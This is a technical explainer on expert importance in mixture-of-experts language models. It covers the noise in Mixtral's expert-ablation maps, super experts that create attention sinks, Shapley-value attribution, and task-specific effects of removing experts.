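An average expert in Mixtral processes 25% of the tokens. This is 0.71 times the highest share, so the busiest expert in the model must process about 35%. The least busy, at 0.22 times the highest share, processes about 8%, and the middle half process between roughly 24% and 27%. An expert that isn't the busiest in its layer could therefore handle nearly as many tokens as the one that is, and a ranking by count will often depend on small differences.

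### How much of the C-Eval map could be noise?

Cui and Yao do not give error bars or state which C-Eval questions they used for the map. They probably used the validation set, which has 1,346 questions with public answers. The answers to the 12,342 test questions are secret, so researchers have to submit their model's answers to a website for scoring. The website accepts five submissions a day, so scoring 257 runs would have taken more than seven weeks.

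A score on 1,346 questions is only an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a score, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.542 \times 0.458}{1346}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. Cui and Yao also do not say whether the prompts for the map contained worked examples, but this makes no difference here. Without examples the model scored 45.8%, which gives exactly the same standard error.

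If the two runs had used different questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.9 points. But each cell compares two runs on the same questions, and most questions get the same answer in both. A question that the intact model and the ablated model both answer correctly adds nothing to the difference. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference for each question and taking the standard error of those differences. If *c* answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the changes in the two directions roughly balance, the formula reduces to

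$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{c}}{n}$$

With 100 changed answers, the standard error is 10/1346, or about 0.7 percentage points. A difference passes the usual 5% test for statistical significance if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 1.5 points, or 20 questions. For example, the difference would pass if disabling the expert turned 60 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right.

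The number of answers that changed is unknown, but an experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B allows a rough estimate. Bandarkar and colleagues switched off up to 0.4% of that model's experts at random, which is the same share as one of Mixtral's 256 experts. If Chinese-Mixtral's answers changed at the same rates, about 52 would have changed, and the standard error would be about 0.5 points.

This error remains even if the model gives the same answers on every run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently across runs, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a run can reveal only prediction noise. Removing an expert might raise the number of correct answers on these 1,346 questions by ten in every run and still make no difference on another set.

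### 256 chances to be wrong

The map also has 256 cells, each a separate comparison. Even if disabling an expert never had any real effect on accuracy, about 13 cells would be statistically significant at the 5% level, and roughly half of those would show an improvement.

The actual number could be far from 13, because all the cells share one baseline. If the intact model happened to get several borderline questions wrong, many of the runs with an expert disabled would get some of them right, and experts across the map would look harmful.

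Picking out the most striking cell makes the problem worse, because among 256 independent cells with no real effect, the largest apparent improvement would typically be about 2.8 standard errors. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the whole map to about 5% requires a threshold of about 3.7 standard errors. The table gives these thresholds in percentage points of accuracy for different numbers of changed answers.

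| Answers that change | Standard error | Needed to pass one 5% test | Largest rise expected by chance in 256 cells | Needed to pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Removing a typical expert from Mixtral seems to have a smaller effect than this. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, disabled one randomly chosen expert in the original Mixtral and averaged the results over five such trials. Average accuracy across nine tests fell from 67.84% to 67.82%, with changes on individual tests ranging from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.8. Perplexity rose from 3.84 to 3.86.

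The red cells in the upper layers of the C-Eval map are therefore weak evidence that those experts do harm. Cui and Yao do not say how much accuracy rose without expert 7 in layer 27. With 100 changed answers, a rise of one point would be unremarkable, and chance alone would produce a rise of about two points somewhere in a map of this size. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) also saw a slight rise in accuracy on GSM8K when they removed one expert from Mixtral, but chance could explain that rise too.

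A follow-up test would take little work. A researcher could use the validation questions to choose the few reddest cells, then submit one set of test answers for each of those experts and one for the intact model. If the same share of answers changed, the standard error on 12,342 questions would be about 0.25 points instead of 0.7. The test would also involve only a handful of comparisons instead of 256, because the researcher would have chosen the experts beforehand.

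Another improvement would be to record the probability the model gives to the correct option, instead of whether it chose that option. Miller recommends this for tests where the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

Perplexity already uses probabilities in this way, so the perplexity map is probably less noisy. But Cui and Yao say only that their held-out set is small, and the tokens in it are not independent. If one document depends heavily on an expert, thousands of its tokens may raise that expert's importance together. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions are about the same passage. An error bar for the perplexity map would have to treat each document as a group.

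The pattern across layers is more reliable than the result for any single expert in an upper layer, because averaging the results for a layer's eight experts reduces independent noise by a factor of about 2.8. The lower layers mattered on both measures, and Dixit and colleagues also found that the first layers of the original Mixtral were important on all their tasks.

The result for expert 3 in layer 1 is also unlikely to be noise. If the most important expert on each map had been picked at random, the two maps would have had a 1 in 256 chance of agreeing. Researchers working with the original Mixtral have since identified the same expert by other methods. Dixit and colleagues switched off many different combinations of experts and found that this one dominated its layer on every kind of task they tried. Su and colleagues looked for experts with extreme outputs and classed it as Mixtral's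 only "super expert", their term for the very few experts whose outputs create the attention sink that later layers rely on.

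## Why does an expert that is not the busiest matter most?

Expert 3 in layer 1 of Mixtral probably matters mostly because of how it processes the first token in the text. Its output for that token is extreme, which changes how later tokens use attention. Su and colleagues described this mechanism in experts of this kind, called super experts. Token counts cannot reveal them, because the first token adds only one to an expert's count.

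### Three routes to the same expert

Cui and Yao found expert 3 by masking one expert at a time. Dixit and colleagues switched off many combinations of experts in Mistral AI's instruction-tuned Mixtral, which averaged 87.8% accuracy on nine tasks, including addition, naming capital cities and recognising languages. Removing expert 3 lowered this average by 16%, while removing the layer's other seven experts together made little difference. They do not say whether the drop was 16 percentage points or 16% of the original score, so the accuracy afterwards was about 72% or about 74%.

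Su and colleagues started from the experts' outputs instead of the model's scores. They recorded the largest value each expert produced, before it was multiplied by the gate weight and added to the residual stream. In Mixtral, expert 3 in layer 1 reached 5,600, and no other expert exceeded 302.

This agreement means little unless all three papers number layers and experts the same way. Dixit and colleagues say they count from 0. Su and colleagues do too, since they number the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0 to 47 and mention an "Expert 0" in another model. Cui and Yao don't say where their layer numbers start, but the match with the other two papers suggests they also start at 0.

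The three teams all worked with the original Mixtral or versions trained from it, so their agreement is strong evidence about one model but does not show that other models have such an expert.

### From the first token to the attention sink

Su and colleagues traced the mechanism in most detail in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has three super experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3 (numbers 68, 92 and 82). It works as follows:

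1. The router gives the first token an exceptionally high score for the super expert. The scores of other tokens are spread more evenly over the experts.
2. The super expert produces an extreme output for this token. The cause is a few unusually large weights in its last weight matrix, the down-projection, which turns the expert's internal result into a vector that can join the residual stream.
3. The layer adds this output to the residual stream, where the extreme value persists through nearly all later layers. Researchers call it a massive activation.
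4. In later attention blocks, the other tokens direct most of their attention to the first token, which has become an attention sink.

The first two steps do not depend on the subject of the text. Su and colleagues saw the same pattern in English web pages, Chinese exam questions, school mathematics, code, legal documents and medical conversations.

The three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B reinforce each other. Su and colleagues found one especially large weight in each expert's down-projection, and all three weights feed the same entry of the residual stream, number 940 of 2,048. When they removed only these three weights, the model still fell into repetition in the example they give.

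*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer. Mixtral fits this description, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B the activation grows over three layers.

Normalization helps explain the link between a massive activation and an attention sink. Before each attention block, the model divides a token's vector by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its entries. Suppose that one of the 2,048 entries is 1,000 and the rest are about 1. The root mean square is then about 22, so the large entry becomes 45 and the others shrink to about 0.045. Those small entries distinguish one word from another, so the attention block receives nearly the same vector whatever the first word is.

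An attention block contains several heads, which compute attention separately and in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key from each available token. A softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and the head uses them to take a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. Su and colleagues found that the first token's key points in much the same direction as the queries of later tokens, so it receives a large weight. But its value vector is short, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

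This arrangement is useful because a head's attention weights have to sum to 1. Even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. Su and colleagues take this explanation from earlier research on models without experts, where massive activations and attention sinks also occur.

Disabling the super experts makes the sink disappear. To measure this, Su and colleagues define a decay rate. With the first token as the only sink, it is

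$$D_{\text{sink}} = 1 - \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{p'_h}{p_h}$$

where *H* is the number of heads, $p_h$ is the share of attention that head *h* gives the first token in the intact model, and $p'_h$ is the share after the removal. The rate is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the sink vanishes entirely. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it was around or above 90% across the layers.

This could do so much damage because attention shifts from the first token to the others. If a head gives the first token 90% of its attention and that share falls by 90%, to 9%, the other tokens' share rises from 10% to 91%. The head then adds about nine times as much of their content to the residual stream as before. The same thing happens at every later position and in many heads at once.

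When an experimenter masks expert 3 in Mixtral, the first token goes to the next-ranked expert instead. This rerouting is unlikely to fully replace expert 3's output, because no other expert in the model has produced an output even a tenth as large.

### Which experts qualify

Su and colleagues wanted a rule that would find super experts without removing anything. Let $a$ be the largest absolute value in an expert's output over a sample of text, before multiplication by the gate weight. The expert is a super expert if it lies in a layer where massive activations form and

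$$a > P_{99.5} \quad \text{and} \quad a > \tfrac{1}{10}\, a_{\max}$$

Here $P_{99.5}$ is the value that 99.5% of the model's experts do not exceed, and $a_{\max}$ is the largest value for any expert.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three super experts reached 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached only 63.5, so the exact thresholds hardly matter. Su and colleagues varied both thresholds for this model, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and found that the number of super experts in each model stayed the same. The boundary is less clear in the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It has ten super experts by this rule, but the weakest reached only 67, just above the threshold of 61.6.

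Some models have no super experts. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to three models. They confirmed the two super experts that Su and colleagues had reported in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, expert 54 in layer 3 and expert 38 in layer 4. They found none in Moonlight, a model with a similar layout, where activations grow smoothly from layer to layer. The third model, OLMoE, has residual stream values about a hundred times smaller than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, too small for the rule to detect anything. A version of the rule that ignores scale picked out expert 9 in layer 1, but removing that expert changed average accuracy by only 0.17 points, which could easily be chance.

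### What happens without them

To test how much super experts matter, Su and colleagues skipped them whenever the router selected them. This is a form of zeroing, but they do not say whether they rescaled the remaining gate weights. They also ran two controls, removing the same number of randomly chosen experts from the whole model in the first and only from the layers that contain super experts in the second. The table shows results for the second control, which is stricter because early layers tend to matter more.

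| Model | Super experts removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Average task score | Score with random experts removed from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 0.48 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 0.53 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 1.93 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 1.93 | 69.4 → 4.0 | 69.0 |
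| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 0.44 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 75.5 |

Removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.05% of its 6,144, lowered its score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 89.6% to 42.4% when the model answered directly. Removing three random experts from the same layers left the score at 89.6%, so neither the number of missing experts nor their layers explain the drop. In Mixtral, removing a single expert lowered the GSM8K score from 57.3% to 24.3%.

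The result for DeepSeek-R1 needs more caution because five of its ten super experts are shared experts. Removing them takes away their ordinary output for every token as well as any extreme output for the first one. The random controls do not account for this, since only one of the 257 experts in each layer is shared and a random draw would rarely pick it. Removing shared experts from other layers would have been a better control. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral have no shared experts, so their results do not have this problem.

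The method of removal also seems to matter. Ali and colleagues masked the same two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so other experts replaced them. Average accuracy on nine tests was 58.0%, compared with 66.8% when two ordinary experts from the same layers were masked. But on MMLU the drop was only 2.5 points, compared with 13.3 points when Su and colleagues skipped the super experts. The replacements may have partly made up for the missing experts, although differences in how the two teams ran the test could also contribute to the gap.

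### Why perplexity can understate the damage

DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest rise in loss in the table but the largest fall in task scores. Its perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18, and it could no longer solve any of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its score on Math-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. A researcher who looked only at perplexity would conclude that the model was worse but still usable.

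Part of the contrast comes from the tests, since DeepSeek-R1 was tested on harder problems than Mixtral. Qwen3-30B-A3B allows a fairer comparison, because Su and colleagues tested it in two modes with the same experts removed. Its average score fell by 22% when it answered directly, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and by 94% when it had to reason at length.

In nearly every Math-500 problem that Su and colleagues reviewed, the damaged models repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length. Perplexity would largely not reveal this failure. To measure perplexity, the experimenter gives the model the correct preceding text at every position, so a bad prediction cannot affect later ones, whereas a model writing its own answer has to continue from its mistakes.

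A small risk at each token adds up over a long answer. Suppose a damaged model has a 0.1% chance of starting an endless loop at each token. It would almost always finish a ten-token answer, but it would finish a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Its average loss per token on ordinary text might hardly change.

Su and colleagues suggest that the loops arise because the disabled super experts normally help the model recognise where a text ends. The evidence is thin. It comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model without experts, in which features associated with a similar extreme weight were most active at the end-of-text token. Disrupted attention could also produce loops, even if super experts have no special role in ending a text.

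Long answers can't fully explain the gap between perplexity and task scores, because the gap also appears on tests that offer a fixed choice of answers. When Ali and colleagues masked only expert 54 in layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, average accuracy on nine such tests was 5.2 points lower than when they masked another expert in that layer, but perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76. An importance map based on perplexity alone could therefore make this expert look fairly unimportant.

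### One token in the count

An average expert in Mixtral processes 512 tokens of a 2,048-token text. If the first token is the only attention sink, it makes up about 0.2% of that load for the expert that receives it, but all 2,047 other tokens can attend to it. The expert's rank by token count depends almost entirely on how many other tokens it receives, which has little to do with the sink.

Average gate weights can mislead in the same way. Huang and colleagues observed low gate weights for one Mixtral expert. If this is the same expert, its gate weight for the first token could still be high, because one token barely affects an average over hundreds of others.

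This explanation of Mixtral's misleading counts is an inference. Su and colleagues show that the router strongly favours super experts for the first token, but they do not report how many tokens those experts process. They also removed the experts for every token, so their results do not separate the effect on the first token from the effect on the rest.

Measurements on Qwen3-30B-A3B support this inference. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) studied a later version of the model as it labeled abusive online comments. The model's three super experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times an even share of the tokens. An even share is 6.25%, so the least busy of the three processed about 0.6% of the tokens. The texts averaged 153 tokens, including the instructions and the answer, so this expert processed roughly one token per text, as one would expect if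 it did almost nothing except create the sink.

Aleksandrov and colleagues also tested using counts to choose which experts to remove. They adapted the model to the task in several ways, such as training extra vectors to place before the comment, and then masked the least-used half of the experts in every layer. In two of the adapted versions, this masked all three super experts and made every answer unreadable. When they spared the super experts and masked the same number of other experts instead, the two versions scored 0.80 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to their original 0.82 and 0.81.

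Ali and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They compared criteria for choosing which experts to delete, and only token count selected expert 54 in layer 3 for deletion. Keeping that expert and otherwise deleting by token count raised average accuracy by 5.5 points with one sample of calibration text and 5.3 with another.

A direct test on Mixtral would be to disable expert 3 in layer 1 for only the first token of each text, and then, in a separate run, for every token except the first. If the sink explains the expert's importance, the first run should raise perplexity from 3.84 to nearly 6.23, even though it changes only one routing decision per text, and the second should leave perplexity close to 3.84. If the second run caused most of the increase instead, the expert's importance would have to come from how it processes the other tokens.

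The experimenter should first check which token is the sink. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that the super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B reached their largest output on the first token of plain text, but on the second token of chat-formatted input. Disabling an expert only for the first token of a chat would miss the sink and wrongly suggest that the expert does not matter.

### Large outputs are not enough

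Ranking experts by the size of their largest output can overstate the importance of some experts near the end of a model, which also have unusually large outputs but can be removed with little harm. When Su and colleagues removed three such experts from layer 47 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rose only from 8.70 to 8.71. Removing two from layer 25 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised it from 6.31 to 6.32. The late experts that stand out in Qwen3-30B-A3B also vary with the text, whereas the super experts stay the same.

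Their position explains much of this. Layer 47 is the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so there is no later attention block where their outputs could create a sink. Their outputs are also less extreme. On the web text that Su and colleagues used, no expert outside the three super experts had an output above 63.5, while the weakest super expert reached 430. The comparison therefore does not show what a late expert would do if its output were as large as a super expert's.

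OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b provides a stronger counterexample. Aleksandrov and colleagues applied Su and colleagues' rule to it and identified two super experts, expert 5 in layer 6 and expert 5 in layer 17. The experts' largest outputs are about 43,000 and 53,000, and each receives about three times an even share of the tokens. Removing both slightly improved the model's score on the comment task, from 0.63 to 0.66, even though they look important by output and by token count. In the adapted versions of the model, the largest drop was from 0.78 to 0.73.

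This is probably because gpt-oss-20b doesn't need a token as a sink. Each of its attention heads has an extra learned score that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token, so attention can go there when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this feature, and describes the penalties that LongCat-Flash's developers added during training to suppress sinks and massive activations. Importance maps of such models may have no single expert that stands out as expert 3 does in Mixtral.

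## Does an expert's importance depend on the task?

Every text has a first token, so the expert that creates Mixtral's attention sink there matters whatever the task. The importance of the other 255 experts could depend on the task. If one of them were vital for arithmetic and useless for naming capital cities, a map of expert importance averaged over the two tasks would understate its importance for arithmetic and overstate it for naming capitals.

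Dixit and colleagues made the fullest comparison, measuring how much each of Mixtral's 256 experts contributes to nine tasks. They switched off experts in many different combinations, because removing one at a time can miss the importance of experts that can replace each other.

### Removing experts in combination

Suppose a model can answer a question as long as it has either expert A or expert B. Removing only one of them changes nothing because the other is still there. Ablating experts one at a time therefore gives both an importance of zero, even though the model fails when both are removed.

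The Shapley value handles this case better. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Start with every expert off and switch them on one by one in some order, recording how much the score rises each time. An expert's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Big[ V\big(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - V\big(S_i(R)\big) \Big]$$

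Here *n* is the number of experts and *R* is one of the *n*! possible orders of them. $S_i(R)$ is the set of experts that come before expert *i* in *R*, and $V(S)$ is the model's score when only the experts in *S* are on.

Experts A and B can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each expert contributes one half.

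The values always add up to the difference between the intact model's score and its score with no experts, which here is ½ + ½ = 1. An expert that never changes the score gets zero, and two experts that contribute equally to every combination get the same value.

An expert's Shapley value does not predict how much performance the model would lose without that expert. Suppose the model now needs a third expert, C, as well as either A or B. Of the six orders in which the experts can be added, C completes the working set in four, and A and B in one each, so their values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. But removing C alone would eliminate all of the model's performance.

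In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), who both later worked on the Mixtral study, compared the two methods on a tiny network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. One neuron seemed to contribute almost nothing when they removed neurons one at a time, but it ranked first when they removed neurons in combination. Even the single removals gave conflicting results. Cutting this neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did hardly any.

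The number of possible orders of 256 experts has more than 500 digits. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

The Shapley value averages the effect of adding an expert to many partial models, which on average lack about half of the other experts. Many of these models probably barely work, and adding one expert to a model that doesn't work usually changes nothing. Single ablation instead measures the effect of removing an expert from the full model, which is the one people actually run.

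### Nine tasks in Mixtral

To save time, Dixit and colleagues compressed Mixtral's weights to 4 bits. Three tasks were arithmetic: addition and subtraction of seven-digit numbers, and multiplication of four-digit numbers, with 30 pairs of numbers each. In five others, the model had to identify the language of 15 sentences, with one task each for English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The last task was to name the capitals of 30 countries according to their methods section, or 20 according to their results.

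They then averaged the contributions of the eight experts in each layer. The early layers mattered for every task. Arithmetic also relied heavily on the middle layers. The capital cities task relied on the first and last layers and hardly at all on the middle ones. Language identification depended most on the first few layers and moderately on the middle ones.

They also correlated the experts' contributions to each task with their contributions to every other task. In layers 0 to 5, the correlations were high for all pairs of tasks. In layers 6 to 31, they stayed high within a domain but dropped sharply between domains. Dixit and colleagues conclude that early experts are general-purpose and later ones specialise. The comparison within domains covers only arithmetic and language identification, because there was only one task on facts.

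The early-layer correlation may be due largely to the one dominant expert among the 48 in layers 0 to 5. If the other 47 experts' contributions to two tasks were unrelated, but the dominant expert lay 20 standard deviations above them on both, the Pearson correlation across all 48 would still be about 0.9. Dixit and colleagues don't report a correlation without this expert, so the other early experts could be more specialised than the figure suggests. This problem doesn't affect the drop between domains in the later layers.

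The values for single experts are also likely to be noisy. Average accuracy over the nine tasks was 87.8%, so if the model scores zero with no experts, the average Shapley value across the 256 experts is about 0.34 percentage points. With 15 sentences, accuracy can only change in steps of 6.7 points. If an expert's contribution varied from order to order with a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging over 1,000 orders would give a standard error of 0.16 points, nearly half the average value. Averaging over the eight experts in a layer would reduce independent errors to about 0.06 points, so the layer patterns are more reliable than the values for single experts.

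### From sums to word problems

Dixit and colleagues next tested whether the arithmetic ranking carries over to GSM8K, whose problems require a model to work out which sums to do. With three worked examples in the prompt, the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the expert that contributed least to arithmetic produced the slight rise in accuracy mentioned earlier. Removing the lowest five lowered accuracy by an average of 4%, and removing the lowest 70, over a quarter of all the experts, lowered it by 14%. (They don't say whether these are percentage points. If they are, 14% leaves an accuracy of 51%, and otherwise about 56%.)

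Removing one expert from the top of the ranking did about as much damage as removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts. The model solved no problems when the top 40 were removed.

So the ranking from simple sums also gives some information about which experts matter for word problems. But the top 40 may not be specific to arithmetic, because they very probably include the dominant expert and others from the early layers, which the model needs for everything. To test whether they serve arithmetic in particular, researchers would have to remove the same 40 and check that the model can still name capitals and recognise languages. Dixit and colleagues report only the GSM8K score.

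### Does removal harm only the matching task?

Removing an expert has a selective effect if it lowers the score on one task and largely spares the others. This does not prove that the expert is specialized for that task, because the task may be easier to disrupt than the others. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task X but not Y and another impairs Y but not X, because a difference in fragility alone cannot produce both results.

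An expert's importance is easily shown to depend on the task when developers assign each expert a domain. In *DEMix Layers*, a 2021 paper on language models with one expert per domain, switching off a domain's expert raised perplexity on that domain's text from 18.2 to 28.5 on average. A model never trained on the domain had a perplexity of 30.6. It is harder to tell whether experts specialise when nobody assigns them a domain.

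*Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts* (Ye, Zha and Ren, 2022) reports an early test of whether an expert's importance depends on the task. The model had three experts in each of 12 layers, and its router chose experts once for each task instead of for each token. Disabling the three experts most closely associated with classification cut the score on an emotion-labelling task from 82.1 to 16.2 but left the score on NumerSense, a question-answering task, at 34.4. Disabling the three most closely associated with question answering cut the NumerSense score to 20.0 and left the emotion-labelling score at 82.1.

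This is a double dissociation, but the routing almost guarantees it. If the router doesn't use an expert for a task, disabling that expert can't change the score. The effect was also uneven. Disabling the same three classification experts lowered the spam detection score only from 63.5 to 62.9.

In a model that routes each token separately, most experts receive some tokens from every task, so their importance is less certain to depend on the task. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts per layer. For each of mathematics, code and science, they listed the 128 experts in each layer with the highest total gate weights, then removed the experts that were on only one of the three lists.

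| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | **67.3** | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | **59.1** | 61.1 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | **55.7** |

Each removal lowered the matching score by between 7.6 and 11.8 points and changed the others by no more than 2.3. This is good evidence that the importance of a group of experts depends on the task. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall in mathematics amounts to about three of them. The science result may also be somewhat inflated, because Dong and colleagues identified the science experts using the main GPQA collection, which includes the harder subset they tested on.

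Languages provide a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep the content fixed by translating the same problems. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on school mathematics problems in eight languages. They masked experts that the router used mainly for one language, in the early, middle or late layers. Masking the Swahili experts in the early layers cut accuracy on Swahili problems from 54.8% to 6.8%, but lowered the average for the other seven languages by only 1.6 points. Masking them in the late layers cut Swahili accuracy to 20.4%, and masking them in the middle layers cut it only to 48.0%.

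German showed no such drop, falling at most from 88.8% to 85.6%. But German has far fewer experts of its own than Swahili, and the middle layers have fewer such experts than the early and late layers. The differences between languages and between layers could therefore partly reflect how many experts were disabled.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, used a stricter test and found much less selectivity. In Cohere's Command A+, an open model with 128 routed experts per layer, they chose six families of 16 experts by how strongly the router favoured them for a language or a skill. They fixed the families and their predictions before removing any experts. A removal counted as selective only if it did more damage than removing random sets of 16 experts, and if the worst damage elsewhere was at most a third of the damage to the family's own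 text. They compared languages with other languages, and skills with other skills.

| Family | Rise in loss on its own text (nats) | Threshold from random sets | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | none given |

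By these figures, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass, though Spanish passes by only 0.002. Code fails by 0.009. When Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error, only Arabic passed. Still, for every family except general reasoning, disabling its experts damaged the family's own kind of text more than disabling random sets did, so importance varied with the text even where it was not confined to one kind.

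Their method may understate selectivity. They appear to have masked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, since they describe experts 30 and 86 as shared by the Arabic and Spanish families without naming a layer. Experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, so a family chosen this way could include specialists in some layers and other kinds of experts in the rest.

### From groups to single facts and single experts

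Bandarkar and colleagues looked for the experts that a model needs for a single fact, which is much narrower than a language or a skill. They asked a model the same question in up to 42 languages, for example which species people usually associate with the first stone tools. The model typically answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. They picked out the experts that had higher gate weights when the answer was right, excluding the first and last layers and experts that were prominent for many questions.

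This gave an average of 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 5,760 routed experts, and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They switched off each question's set of up to 25 experts together and asked the question again. The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
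| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| A random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to task dependence. If the sets had contained experts that help with factual questions in general, disabling another question's set would have done nearly as much damage as disabling the question's own set.

However, both baselines are fairly easy to beat. These models use only eight of 128 experts per token in each layer, so a random set will mostly contain experts that the question hardly uses. The same is probably true of experts picked for another question. A harder baseline would be experts with equally high gate weights on the same question but no link to answering it correctly.

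The method also works only for facts that the model recalls unreliably, since it needs wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Removal was much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. Removal rarely eliminated a fact completely. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for 69 of 381 questions, and Qwen3-30B-A3B for 38 of 325. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the models can often retrieve the same fact through other experts.

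If other experts can take over even when 20 are missing, removing one should have little effect. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) found this to be the case. The researchers selected experts that the router often chooses for words about religion or for clock times. They gave the model 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts on each subject, removed one such expert in one layer, and compared the result with removing a matched expert not linked to that subject. If the selected expert were specialised, removing it should have lowered the probability of suitable answers more than removing the control did.

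Removing the expert linked to a topic did not have a reliably different effect from removing a control expert. For religion, removing the linked expert lowered the log-probability of the expected answer by 0.04 nats more than removing the control did, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02. This does not rule out a small effect, since a drop of 0.11 nats would make the answer about 10% less likely.

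The prompts about time could hardly have shown an effect on the model's preference for time words, because the intact model already gave 99.98% of its probability to clock-time tokens. Even a removal that doubled the total probability of all other tokens would have lowered this figure by only 0.02 percentage points. Athmaram and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive.

A single expert can make a large difference to a particular prediction. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), zeroing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability that "brain" would follow "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was one of the strongest effects in the experiment. The result alone doesn't show that the expert specializes in medicine, because removing it might also change predictions about other subjects.

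Task dependence is therefore clearer for layers and groups of experts than for single experts. This could be because single experts are less specialised. Another likely reason is that a masked expert's replacement may have nearly the same effect, whereas masking a whole group also removes many of the likely replacements.

The other reason is that an expert's speciality may be much narrower than what a test covers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes an expert in layer 14 of OLMoE that completes the jargon of role-playing games, such as linking "DR" with "damage reduction". Removing this expert could make the model much worse at a few sentences about games without changing its score on any standard benchmark.

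### How the test can create the difference

Some of the apparent dependence on the task comes from how researchers measure it. Salomone and colleagues scored the same removals in several ways and got different results. When they removed the mathematics family, the likelihood of correct solutions suggested that the damage was selective. But when the model produced its own answers, accuracy fell by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, so the damage no longer looked selective. Those drops amount to only four questions out of 25 and about nine out of 80. Removing the code family did not change accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29 nats.

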